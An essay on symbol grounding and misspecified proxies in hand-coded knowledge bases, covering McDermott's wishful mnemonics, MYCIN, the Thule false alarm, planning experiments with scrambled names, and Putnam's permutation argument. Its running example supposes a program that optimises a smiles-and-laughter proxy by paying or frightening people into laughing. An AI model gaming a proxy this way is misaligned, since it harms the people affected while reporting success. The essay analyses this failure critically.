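# Symbol grounding and misspecified proxies in hand-coded knowledge bases

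## Hand-coded knowledge and the two ways it can fail

A knowledge base is a set of statements written in symbols, and rules for inferring more statements from them. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, many artificial intelligence researchers tried to build intelligent programs by writing knowledge bases by hand. They asked doctors what they knew about infections, or asked themselves what everyone knows about ordinary objects, then wrote down the answers one statement at a time and had a program combine them. A goal can also be written as a statement in the knowledge base.

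Hand-coded knowledge can fail in two ways. Its symbols may have no connection to the things their names suggest, which is the symbol grounding problem. Or the symbols may be connected to those things, but the conditions people wrote with them leave out part of what those people wanted. A program that works towards such conditions works towards a misspecified proxy, a stand-in for the goal that can be satisfied without achieving the goal. The two failures can look alike from outside, since in both cases the program does something useless or harmful and describes it with a reassuring word.

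### What a knowledge base contains

A symbol here is a token, such as HAPPY, that a program handles by its form alone. The program can copy or move the token and check whether it has the same shape as another. Some symbols name individuals, such as RUTH. Others, called predicates, combine with these names to make statements, such as SMILES(RUTH). An IS-A link places one symbol under another in a hierarchy, but the link can mean different things. A link from DOG to MAMMAL puts one kind inside another, while a link from FIDO to DOG puts an individual into a kind. Ronald Brachman's *What is-a is and isn't* (1983) catalogued the common readings of the link, pointed out differences between systems that looked very similar, and suggested that designers break IS-A into its component meanings and build with those instead.

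A very small knowledge base, with a goal attached, might look like this:

```
IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)
if SMILES(x) and LAUGHS(x) then HAPPY(x)
SMILES(RUTH)
LAUGHS(RUTH)

Goal: make HAPPY(x) true of as many x as possible
```

The IS-A line comes from AI researcher Drew McDermott's criticism of programs that rely on suggestive names. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, retells this criticism.

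The program's inference procedure applies the rules by matching. It takes the first condition, SMILES(x), and searches the store for a statement of the same form. SMILES(RUTH) matches if x is RUTH, so the procedure replaces x with RUTH in the rest of the rule. It then finds LAUGHS(RUTH) and adds HAPPY(RUTH) to the store. If the store had held LAUGHS(TOM) instead, the rule would not have applied, because x would have had to be RUTH in one condition and TOM in the other.

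A human reader would also conclude that Ruth is in some state of mind, because anyone who knows English connects HAPPY with HAPPINESS, probably without noticing. The program cannot draw this conclusion, because the two are different tokens and no line in the store connects them.

The reader supplies an interpretation, which assigns things, properties and relations to the symbols, so that RUTH stands for a certain woman and SMILES for the property of smiling. The inference procedure never uses this interpretation. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, included this point in what he called the knowledge representation hypothesis. University at Buffalo's *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* quotes his formulation, in which an intelligent process contains structures that outside observers take to represent its knowledge, and the process reacts only to the form of these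 structures "without regard to what they mean or represent".

Real systems were built the same way on a larger scale. MYCIN, a 1970s program, advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about symptoms and laboratory results, applied if-then rules to the answers, and recommended antibiotics. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, noted that MYCIN had symbols for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Within its intended use, it still scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease.

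### Why researchers expected intelligence from symbols

Results like MYCIN's fitted the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Newell and Simon (1975) had set out in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds physical patterns (symbols), combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. The hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" here means that anything with general intelligence, including people, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means that a large enough physical symbol system could, with further organisation, produce general intelligence.

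This does not require people to write the symbols by hand, but if the sufficiency half is true, it is sensible to write more symbols and organise them better.

Newell and Simon offered the hypothesis as an empirical generalisation and admitted that they could not derive it from logic. Their evidence was twenty years of working programs. Chess programs had progressed from playing legal moves with some sign of purpose to the level of human beginners, and within ten or fifteen years had started to compete with serious amateurs. Psychologists had also had some success in modelling human problem-solving with programs, partly from records of people thinking aloud. Newell and Simon also argued that the hypothesis had no rival, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown that its mechanisms could account for intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. This argument has held up least well.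 *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes language models, which learn statistical regularities from text, as the dominant paradigm through early 2026. But it is disputable whether these models are a rival to the hypothesis or an instance of it, because Newell and Simon's definition comes close to fitting any general-purpose computer.

They also addressed meaning. On their account, logicians first made progress by treating symbols as meaningless tokens in a game, and meaning returned in 1956 with list processing, in which a symbol in memory gives access to another structure by holding its address. They called this relation designation: an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. (They used "interpretation" to mean a machine carrying out a process that an expression designates.) The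 definition allows for objects in the world, but their model of designation was inside the machine. When colleagues asked which list finally held the data, the answer was that there were only symbols designating other symbol structures. An address is enough to lead from one list to another, but making a symbol depend on Ruth's face takes something more. Stevan Harnad later posed the question of what more is needed as the grounding problem.

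### Grounding failure and specification failure

Suppose the HAPPY program runs on a computer with no camera or microphone. SMILES(RUTH) is in the store because a programmer typed it. The symbol HAPPY has only borrowed meaning, since it is connected to happiness only through people reading its name. To pursue its goal, the program can invent the tokens X1, X2 and X3, enter SMILES and LAUGHS for each, and derive HAPPY three times. The number of HAPPY statements can grow as fast as memory allows without affecting anyone. This is a grounding failure because the symbols do not track what their names suggest.

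Connecting a symbol to a sensor helps, but the symbol can still miss its referent. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) recounts that on October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Everybody wanted the system to warn of missiles, but it had mistaken radar reflections from the risen moon for them. Smith also mentions traffic lights with metal detectors under the road, which often fail to detect cyclists because a bicycle contains too little iron.

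Specification failure is clearest when the sensors are perfect. Even if the HAPPY program had a detector that entered SMILES(x) exactly when x smiles, and another just as good for laughter, the rule would still give HAPPY for an actor in a comedy but not for someone quietly content with a book. The designer wants people to be happy (the target), but the program counts people who smile and laugh (the proxy).

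An optimising program searches its available actions for the one with the highest score. While the program only records what people do, smiles and laughter may be a fair guide to happiness, since people mostly smile and laugh when they are enjoying themselves. Once it optimises for smiles and laughter, it looks for the easiest way to produce them, and paying people to laugh, or frightening them into it, may well be easier than improving their lives. Goodhart's law describes this tendency of a measure to stop indicating its target once something optimises it.

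Smith's own example of a specification failure comes from arithmetic, where grounding is hardly an issue because the symbols don't have to match an outside world. A programmer who wants to factor numbers specifies that, given C, a program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer then writes the program and proves that it meets the specification. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer wanted 2 and 7. The programmer then adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new specification too. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to stop saying "proof of correctness" and speak of relative consistency, because the proof shows that a program is consistent with a specification, and both may differ from what the programmer meant.

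A flawed proxy need not be disastrous if an exact test can expose its errors, as in chess. Newell and Simon point out that checkmate is a simple, exact test for winning, but that no known method generates winning moves directly. Players and programs therefore rely on proxies, which are approximate and often erroneous measures of how likely a line of play is to lead to a win. When these proxies mislead a program, it loses, and the exact test exposes the error. HAPPY has no comparable test, because the program can check for happiness only with the rule that is itself in question.

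In the version of the running example with perfect sensors, HAPPY still does not track happiness, so by a strict reading of the definition this also looks like a grounding failure. To separate the two failures, one has to check the symbols that the rules start from, here SMILES and LAUGHS. If those symbols are grounded correctly and the conclusion is still wrong, the fault lies in the rule. The classification therefore depends somewhat on which symbols one treats as basic. Thule, for example, could be redescribed as a station with a good symbol for radar echoes and a bad rule for inferring missiles from them. Under either description, the practical question is whether to fix how the system detects things or what its designers asked it to do.

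Either failure can occur without the other. A second device helps fill the table. It is a camera that should photograph a group when everybody smiles, so the smile itself is the target.

| | What people wrote matches the target | What people wrote differs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbols track what their names suggest** | The camera has a reliable smile detector and takes the picture its owner wanted. | The HAPPY program has reliable detectors and pays people to smile and laugh. Smith's factoring program returns 1 and 14. |
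| **Symbols do not track what their names suggest** | The camera's detector responds to a grinning face on a poster. The station at Thule reports the moon as missiles. | The HAPPY program has no sensors and fills its store with invented tokens. Even with good sensors it would count smiles and laughter. |

Defining the target as "what the designer wants" leaves open who the designer is. Smith imagines a people who want peace, a president who takes this to mean a strong defence, a defence department that takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician who has to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The program may do exactly what the technician intended without doing what the president or the people wanted.

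### Answering and acting

McCarthy illustrates the limits of MYCIN, a program that advised physicians, with a cholera case. Told that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. This is a specification failure, because the rules concern bacteria and the goal is to keep the patient alive. The physician using MYCIN makes up for it by knowing that the diarrhoea needs treatment and looking elsewhere for how to treat it. The physician also connects MYCIN's symbols to a body by examining the patient and typing in the findings. In a draft abstract, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), McCarthy had made the general point that until programs have some general common sense, a human will have to judge whether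 a program is usable in a given situation.

If the same program is connected to a drug pump, its code doesn't change, but the patient never gets the treatment for diarrhoea. Smith's explanation is that every model must leave things out, because a model that included everything would be useless, whereas an action leaves nothing out. The drug goes into the whole patient, including everything the model ignores. A system that acts also creates some of the cases it classifies. A HAPPY program that only answers questions will sometimes be wrong about an actor, but one that acts on its goal can meet it by getting people to pretend to be happy.

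Human readers also fill in what specifications leave out. Smith considers what a contract for a refrigerator should contain, starting with an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, power use of at most 200 watts, and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag might meet those terms, and so might an appliance that throws projectiles when the door opens. Contracts still work because people interpret them using common sense that nobody could write out in full.

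At Thule, too, people assessed the warning before any response. Smith credits an informal conference of officials, who took into account that the system was new, tensions were fairly low, and Khrushchev was in New York. In *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, the Canadian air marshal in command spent some 15 to 20 minutes checking the warning. The accounts differ in emphasis, but in both, people had time to look beyond the warning itself and did so. Smith told the story because designers were then proposing systems that would decide on a launch within seconds. He did not think that putting a human in the loop would solve the problem. A person with the same few seconds worried him for much the same reasons, and he noted that the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had ample opportunity to intervene but failed to do so appropriately.

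The two failures need different repairs. The station at Thule needed a better way of telling missiles from the moon. Improving the smile detector would not fix the HAPPY program. If the detector is already perfect, there is nothing to improve, and if it is poor, improving it makes the program more efficient at collecting smiles. A reader who silently corrects a program's answers, filling in what the words mean and what the rules leave out, gets little indication of which repair the program needs before anyone lets it act.

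## What the names of symbols contribute

The IS-A line in the HAPPY program came from Drew McDermott, who wanted his colleagues to stop crediting programs with the thoughts that symbol names suggest to people. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability". He valued researchers' willingness to explore weird ideas, but thought sloppy thinking was damaging the field's credibility. According to Paine (2009), in a post also called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the paper ridicules three mistakes that McDermott admitted to making.

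In programming, a mnemonic is a name that helps people remember what a piece of code is for. A wishful mnemonic describes what the programmer would like the code to do instead of what it does. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces McDermott's example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott says this researcher is begging the question "until proven innocent", and is the person most likely to be misled by the name. He advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

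McDermott also used a real example, the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon had helped to write. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes his complaint that the name caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction". He proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead, which describes the same program without suggesting that it can solve problems in general.

McDermott suggested a test for symbols inside a knowledge base. Lisp, the language of most AI programs at the time, has a function called gensym that generates symbols with meaningless names. The programmer should put these in key places and see whether the system still looks impressive. If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the statement that happiness is a state of mind becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious".

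Scrambling the names of a program's symbols tests the programmer's judgement. On its own, the test proves little, since plenty of sound code looks dubious with scrambled names. It matters because the renaming makes no difference to the program.

### Why renaming leaves every derivation intact

Let r be a renaming that replaces each name in a knowledge base with a new token, never using the same token for two names, and let r(S) be the statement S after the renaming. The renaming doesn't change variables such as x or the logical words "if", "and" and "then", because the inference procedure has special instructions for them. The claim is that the program can derive S from the original knowledge base exactly when it can derive r(S) from the renamed one.

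The proof goes step by step through a derivation.

1. If S is already in the original store, r(S) is in the renamed store, so statements that need no steps cause no trouble.
2. Suppose the claim holds for everything the program has derived so far, and that its next step applies the rule "if A(x) and B(x) then C(x)" to an individual c. To do this it must have found A(c) and B(c). The renamed store then contains the renamed versions of both, along with the renamed rule. Matching only checks whether tokens are the same, and r turns the same token into the same token everywhere. The renamed rule therefore applies to r(c), and the program adds the renamed version of C(c).
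3. The renamed program also can't derive anything extra. Since r never merges two names, it can be run backwards, and the argument in step 2 then turns any derivation in the renamed store into a derivation in the original.

Step 3 requires the renaming to be one-to-one. Suppose the store holds SMILES(RUTH) and LAUGHS(TOM), so nobody counts as happy. If RUTH and TOM both become X1, then X1 both smiles and laughs, and the program wrongly concludes that X1 is happy. The proof extends to richer logics, because their inference rules are also patterns that any name can fill.

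There are two practical exceptions. If a program's code mentions a name directly, as when it has a special routine for following IS-A links, the programmer has to change the name there too. And if a program tries its symbols in alphabetical order, renaming them affects it only by changing that order, which may change which conclusions it reaches before it runs out of time.

The argument from renaming to meaning can now be put as follows.

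1. The program handles its symbols only by checking which tokens are the same and which differ.
2. A one-to-one renaming preserves all of this, and so preserves every derivation.
3. The English names therefore make no difference to what the program does.
4. If a name gave a symbol meaning for the program, it would make some difference to what the program does or could do.
5. So if HAPPY means happiness to the program, something other than its name makes it so.

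Premise 4 is the most open to dispute. A sentence in a book can be about happiness even though the book does nothing with it, and someone could argue that HAPPY is about happiness in the same way, simply because the programmer meant it to be. I think the argument can grant this. The sentence gets its meaning from the people who write and read it, and HAPPY already had this kind of borrowed meaning.

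The argument rules out names as a source of meaning, but the symbols could still get meaning from other sources. People's words are just as arbitrary. For example, a German speaker says "Glück" where an English speaker says "happiness" or "luck". If everybody agreed to replace the words of English with new ones, people would understand the world just as well once they had learned the list. Renaming the symbols preserves the pattern of connections among them and whatever ties them to things outside the program. The argument does not establish whether either is enough for meaning.

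### The HAPPY program without its names

With gensyms throughout, the running example looks like this:

```
G1(G2, G3)
if G4(x) and G5(x) then G6(x)
G4(G7)
G5(G7)

Goal: make G6(x) true of as many x as possible
```

The program derives G6(G7), just as it derived HAPPY(RUTH) before. But a reader could take G7 to be a road, G4 to mean "is wet", G5 "is below freezing" and G6 "is slippery", with the top line recording that slipperiness is a hazard. Nothing in the store counts against this reading. A program meant to make people happy would be equally well described as one whose goal is to maximize the number of dangerous roads.

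Eliezer Yudkowsky adapts McDermott's test in *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, by asking whether somebody who saw only G1071(G1072, G1073) could work out that the program was meant to represent happiness, and not hamburgers or apples. If not, the connection to happiness came entirely from the English names, which "don't grow back" once deleted.

With perfect detectors, some of the renamed symbols in the example can still be identified. A reader watching the program run would notice that G4 appears whenever somebody smiles and G5 whenever somebody laughs, and could label both correctly without having seen the original names. This is good evidence that they are grounded. But the natural label for G6, originally HAPPY, would be "smiles and laughs", and I can't see how anybody would arrive at "happy". So the renaming test can expose a specification failure as well as a grounding failure.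 The word "happy" implies more than the rule's conditions establish, and this gap is easy to miss when the symbol is named HAPPY.

### Regenerating a deleted fact

Yudkowsky's essay also proposes testing whether a system could produce a fact again if somebody deleted it. His example is an "Artificial Arithmetician" that stores the line Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen and plays it back. Without that line, it has no answer until a human types it in again, whereas a program that can add would work out the sum. Someone who has only been told that two plus four equals six also cannot work out two plus five from that fact.

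Yudkowsky applies the same test to people. Someone who believes that light is waves because a physicist said so can answer "waves" when asked what light is made of, but might have the same expectations if the physicist had said "little curvy things" instead. If this person forgot the sentence, they could recover it only by asking a physicist again. Yudkowsky connects this to McDermott's remark that the problem is to get the hearer to "notice" what it has been told. A stored statement hasn't been noticed in this sense if it changes no other conclusion or expectation, whatever its words suggest.

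Yudkowsky says the test comes in degrees. He thinks he could prove the Pythagorean theorem again if he lost every proof of it, but is less sure he would notice there was a theorem to prove if he lost the theorem too. The HAPPY program passes at the shallowest level, because it can derive HAPPY(RUTH) again after somebody deletes it. If somebody deletes SMILES(RUTH), the program needs a camera to get it back. If somebody deletes the rule, neither version of the program can recover it, since nothing else in the store or the detectors contains information about what happiness is.

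As a test of meaning, this is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Almost nobody could regenerate the date of the Battle of Hastings without looking it up, yet people who know the date know something about the battle. A pocket calculator regenerates seven plus six perfectly but has no connection to any seven things. The test seems better at showing how much of a system's knowledge is interconnected than what its symbols refer to. It is still useful for a hand-coded knowledge base, because somebody has to keep supplying and correcting by hand any fact that the system can't derive or observe for itself.

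### Planning problems with scrambled names

The renaming proof assumes a program with no prior knowledge of any particular word. But a language model has learned from text how people use words like "stack" and "pick up", so an experimenter can measure how much the names in a knowledge base affect its performance.

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues changed the names in Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a hand moves blocks on a table, holding one at a time. The problem states which actions exist, what must be true before each action and what it changes. The solver has to find a sequence of actions that turns the starting arrangement into a given goal. In the disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, the rules stay the same, but "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and a block that was on the table now has the property "planet". Another version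 uses random strings instead of misleading words. The renaming was meant to test whether language models reason abstractly about the rules or rely on what they know about the words. The idea comes from planning research, and *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that Drew McDermott created an earlier disguised problem called Mystery.

A classical planner, which searches possible actions by following the stated rules, behaves like the program in the proof. *PlanBench* (2022), the group's collection of test problems, points out that the normal and disguised versions are identical for such a planner. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the widely used planner Fast Downward solved all 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems in about a quarter of a second each.

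GPT-4, by contrast, solved 210 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, but only one when the names were replaced with misleading words and none when they were replaced with random strings. These results are from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a later paper with almost the same title as the first. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made no significant difference. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview, an OpenAI model that produces long reasoning before it answers, did far better on every version, but its score still fell steeply when the names changed.

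Two more recent experiments cover other models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight planning domains, some with hundreds of blocks or passengers. Each model had one attempt at each problem with normal names and one with random strings for every action, property and object, and a separate program checked the plans. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld problems and scrambled a growing share of the names, so that they could compare results on the same problem. They tested only one model, the older Qwen 2.5-72B.

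| System | Problems | Normal names | Misleading words | Random or meaningless strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 Blocksworld | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 600 Blocksworld | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 40 Blocksworld | 67.5% | – | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 in eight domains | 6% | – | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 360 in eight domains | 44% | – | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 360 in eight domains | 57% | – | 42% |
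| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 in eight domains | 68% | – | 64% |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 360 in eight domains | 65% | – | 65% |

Scores are comparable only within a set of problems. Every language model in the table solved fewer problems without the names, so the names do carry information for these systems. The losses varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 lost about two fifths of the problems it had solved, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, lost 14 out of 245 and stayed about level with the classical planner. Models released since then may have narrowed the gap further.

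Debnath and colleagues' intermediate results follow the same pattern. The model solved 62.5% of the problems with a quarter of the names scrambled, 47.5% with half, and 37.5% with three quarters. With only 40 problems, the small differences mean little, and even the confidence intervals for no scrambling and complete scrambling overlap slightly. The model never refused to answer, but as more names were scrambled, it produced more plans with malformed actions or actions that the rules did not allow at that point.

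It's less clear that the whole loss is a loss of meaning, which is what Debnath and colleagues conclude. Models usually process an unfamiliar string as several fragments, which makes it harder to copy and track than a common word. This could account for some of the malformed actions. Misleading words don't have this problem, but they carry the wrong associations. GPT-4 failed with both, so the difficulty of handling unfamiliar strings can't fully explain its failures. o1-preview did better with misleading words than with random strings, although the two tests also differed in how they presented the problems.

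A language model sometimes relies on its training instead of the problem it is given. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), by Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky, describes a model that had trained on planning problems but had never seen the disguised version of Blocksworld. It produced no valid plans for that version and tended to use the original Blocksworld actions, which no longer existed in the problem. This looks much more like recalling familiar answers than following the stated rules.

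Gemini 3.1 Pro could have succeeded in a similar way, by recognising the scrambled domains and using what it already knew about them, but recognition doesn't seem to be what kept its score up. Corrêa and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. It had a net loss of seven problems out of 104 in those four domains, and lost only seven out of 141 in the four it never recognised. The model did use many more reasoning tokens on the scrambled problems. I wouldn't take that as evidence that it can't reason, since I'd guess most people would also work more slowly through a page of random strings than a page about blocks.

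These results don't refute the renaming argument, because the experimenters rename only half of the system. They change the words in the problem but not in the trained model, which still links what it has learned about "stack" to the word "stack". The HAPPY program would also stop working if someone renamed SMILES in the store but not in the rule. If someone renamed every word consistently in the training text too, and trained the model again from an equivalent starting point, it would do as well with the new words as it now does with English. Even here the letters contribute nothing, because the model relies on the connections it has learned for each word. A hand-coded knowledge base has no such connections beyond the lines that people typed in.

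For premise 3, this means that names contribute nothing in a program that has only the rules it was given about them, but can contribute a lot in one that has learned how people use them. It remains open whether these learned connections connect a word to the world or only to other words.

### Labels on probabilities and neural networks

McDermott aimed his criticism at symbolic programs, but it is hard to see why it should stop there. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which nodes stand for variables and arrows show which variables directly influence which. In a small one, RAIN and SPRINKLER might both point to WET-GRASS. If the two causes are independent, the network computes the probability of any combination as

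P(rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler).

The labels play no part in the calculation. Changing them to FLU, ALLERGY and SNEEZING while keeping the same numbers would produce a tiny model of medicine. John Wentworth's 2022 post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* states the general claim in its title. People tend to find a logical or probabilistic model easier to understand than a neural network, partly because someone has given its symbols helpful names. A fair comparison of the two would remove those names first.

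The diagram keeps some advantages without its labels, largely because it is small. A reader can still see that two variables are independent causes of a third, and can check every number in the network. Nobody can do this by looking at millions of weights, and a hand-written network with a million unlabelled nodes would lose most of these advantages too.

I think a better reply is that people can support a label with evidence. If the values for RAIN come from a rain gauge, somebody who knows the node only as G1 can follow the wire to the gauge and work out what the node is for. Similarly, researchers who study the insides of neural networks usually find a component first, look at which inputs activate it, and then name it. They can test the name by strengthening or suppressing the component and checking whether the network's output changes as they would expect from the name. This is close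 to what McDermott asked of the researcher with the G0034 loop, whereas a wishful programmer starts with the name.

A name given to a component afterwards can still be wrong. A researcher might label a component FRENCH because it responds to French text, when it is actually responding to accented letters. It would then also respond to Portuguese, but a researcher who looked only at French and English examples wouldn't know. The label would go beyond the evidence, much as HAPPY went beyond smiles and laughter. A reasonable precaution is to give the component to a second researcher as G0034, without the label, and ask them to predict what it will respond to next.

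Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, took up McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonics" in a 2021 essay, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful mnemonics* (2026) says that she counts their lure as one of several fallacies in AI, and that her definition concerns terms people associate with human intelligence. It also reports that she has since applied the phrase to the way researchers talk about the reasoning text that newer models produce. Researchers who call that text "reasoning" partly prejudge whether it contributes to a model's answer the way reasoning contributes to a person's.

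Banning such words would be impractical. A large program whose parts all had names like G0034 would be nearly impossible to maintain, and a description of a language model that avoided every word for thinking would be hard to follow. McDermott's phrase "until proven innocent" puts the burden of proof on the person who chose the name, but allows that they can meet it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score with random strings is an example of how someone might do so for the word "planning", since the model kept producing valid plans after the experimenters removed the helpful names.

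## Whether relations among symbols can fix their meaning

Renaming every symbol in a knowledge base removes whatever the English names suggested but leaves the connections among the symbols unchanged. The strongest defence of hand-coding relies on those connections. Its supporters can concede that IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) means very little on its own and still argue that if people write enough interlocking statements, only one sensible interpretation will fit them all.

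The AI researcher Patrick Hayes turned this idea into a research programme. His "Naive Physics Manifesto" (1978) proposed writing down what everybody knows about the everyday physical world, for example that water runs out of a cup when someone tips it over. He preferred to do this in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some". He wanted the theory to cover the whole range of everyday phenomena in reasonable detail, within one formal framework. He also wanted it to be dense, with many facts for each concept, because he thought a theory with too few facts would fail to fix what its tokens mean.

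Daniel Bobrow's 1965 program for solving algebra word problems had only sparse connections among its symbols. Marvin Minsky's *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) describes a problem in which the uncle of Bill's father is twice as old as Bill's father, who in two years will be three times as old as Bill, and the three ages add up to 92. (Bill is 8, his father 28 and the uncle 56.) The program treated "is" as usually meaning "equals". It had no information connecting "age" or "old" with time, and treated both as numbers to put into equations. The same equations would fit a problem about three people who own 92 coins between them and are about to receive two more each. A denser theory would exclude the coins, because it would include facts such as that ages rise on their own and that fathers are older than their sons.

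Hayes imagined a committee whose members would each formalise one cluster of concepts, such as liquids or support, and then fit the results together. The committee never met, and few of the manifesto's many admirers took up the project, so nobody found out how dense a theory of everyday physics would have to be.

Minsky defended a looser version of the same idea. He held that "three" gets its meaning from several procedures that support one another. A child can count three things by touching each of them once while reciting the number words, or pair them off with a standard set of three. The child can also see them as a pair and a single thing, or as a square with one corner missing. If one procedure fails, another may work, and comparing them gives the child something to think about. Mathematicians prefer a single chain of definitions because any error breaks it, and they want to find errors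 at once. Minsky thought such chains served mathematics well but described human thinking poorly.

He saw nothing wrong with circular definitions, since each part of a circle can give some meaning to the others, much as each strand of a rope helps to hold the rest. But he didn't claim that a web of definitions connects to the world by itself. He attributed that connection to the senses and muscles, which keep people's ideas close enough to their surroundings that they rarely walk into walls. He warned that machines left to build their own inner networks could end up in "solipsistic isolation". His own example also involves more than symbols, because it includes touching and pairing off actual objects.

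A reader can easily distinguish the symbols in a web of statements by their positions in it. This may be why people also expect the web to determine what the symbols stand for, which is a different task.

### Telling symbols apart by their connections

Suppose a knowledge base about the seasons uses A for spring, B for summer, C for autumn and D for winter, and R(A, B) means that spring is followed by summer:

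```
R(A, B)
R(B, C)
R(C, D)
R(D, A)
```

A symmetry of this store is a rearrangement of its symbols that leaves the same set of statements. Moving every season one place forward turns R(A, B) into R(B, C), R(B, C) into R(C, D), and so on, which produces the same four statements. Moving the seasons two or three places forward, or leaving them where they are, also works, so the store has four symmetries. A reader who sees only the letters can tell that four things form a cycle but can't work out which of them is spring.

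Adding the statement H(B, D), meaning that summer is hotter than winter, removes every symmetry except the one that leaves every letter in place. Moving every season forward one place would turn the statement into H(C, A), two places into H(D, B), and three into H(A, C), none of which is in the store. Each of the four letters now has a position that no other letter shares.

| What the store contains | Symmetries | Why |
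|---|---|---|
| Four names and nothing else | 24 | Any order of the four will do (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). |
| Which seasons are next to each other | 8 | A can move to any of four places and B to either side of it, and the rest follows. |
| Which season follows which | 4 | The direction excludes reversing the circle. |
| Which follows which, and H(B, D) | 1 | Only B is hotter than something. |

How well a web of facts separates its symbols depends more on whether the facts differ from symbol to symbol than on how many facts there are. Adding that each season lasts about three months gives the store four more statements but removes no symmetries, because the same fact holds for every season. McCarthy doubted that density was the right criterion for Hayes's theory, partly because there is no settled way to count facts. Two statements joined by "and" could count as one fact or two.

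The HAPPY program does not achieve even this, because swapping SMILES and LAUGHS throughout leaves its store unchanged. Without the English names, nobody could tell which was which.

Even a web with no symmetries can fit more than one subject. The seasons store, with H(B, D) included, also fits dawn, noon, dusk and midnight if R still means "is followed by" and H means "is brighter than". Each letter has its own position in the web, but B could be summer or noon. Hayes could reply that more facts would settle it, such as that crops grow between A and C. This works for a reader who already knows what "crops" and "grow" stand for, but in the store they would be two more tokens whose meanings had to be fixed.

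### Putnam's permutation argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that adding more statements can never settle what symbols refer to. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) illustrates this with three words and five individuals, though three individuals are enough.

A small example world contains Ruth, Tom and a street lamp. Ruth is the only one smiling. The lamp is taller than Tom, and Tom is taller than Ruth. The knowledge base has a name for each of the three, a predicate SMILES, and a relation TALLER.

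1. Begin with the interpretation that the programmer intended, in which RUTH stands for Ruth and SMILES applies to whoever is smiling.
2. Choose a permutation, which is a reshuffling of the things in the world. This one replaces Ruth with Tom, Tom with the lamp, and the lamp with Ruth.
3. Let each name stand for the replacement of its old referent. RUTH now stands for Tom.
4. Change the predicates to match. SMILES applied to Ruth, so it now applies to her replacement, Tom. TALLER held between the lamp and Tom, so it now holds between Ruth and the lamp.

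| Symbol | Intended interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| RUTH | Ruth | Tom |
| TOM | Tom | the lamp |
| LAMP | the lamp | Ruth |
| SMILES applies to | Ruth | Tom |
| TALLER holds between | lamp and Tom, lamp and Ruth, Tom and Ruth | Ruth and lamp, Ruth and Tom, lamp and Tom |

Every true statement is still true, and every false one is still false. SMILES(RUTH) was true because SMILES applied to Ruth, and it is true now because SMILES now applies to Tom. SMILES(TOM) is still false because SMILES doesn't apply to the lamp.

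To prove this in general, let I be the intended interpretation and π the permutation. A statement P(a) is true under I when the thing I(a) is in the set I(P). It is true under the new interpretation when π(I(a)) is in the set of replacements for the members of I(P). These conditions hold in the same cases because π never gives two things the same replacement. The same argument works for relations such as TALLER, with pairs of things instead of single things. The truth of a statement built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth of its parts. "Every" and "some" range over the whole world, and everything in the world is π's replacement for something. So every statement keeps its truth value, however complicated it is.

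Adding axioms therefore can't single out the intended interpretation. Any axiom that is true under the intended interpretation is also true under the permuted one, so adding it doesn't rule the permuted one out. If the axiom introduces a new symbol, the same procedure reinterprets that symbol along with the rest. The number of possible permutations also grows quickly with the number of things, from six for three things to 3,628,800 for ten.

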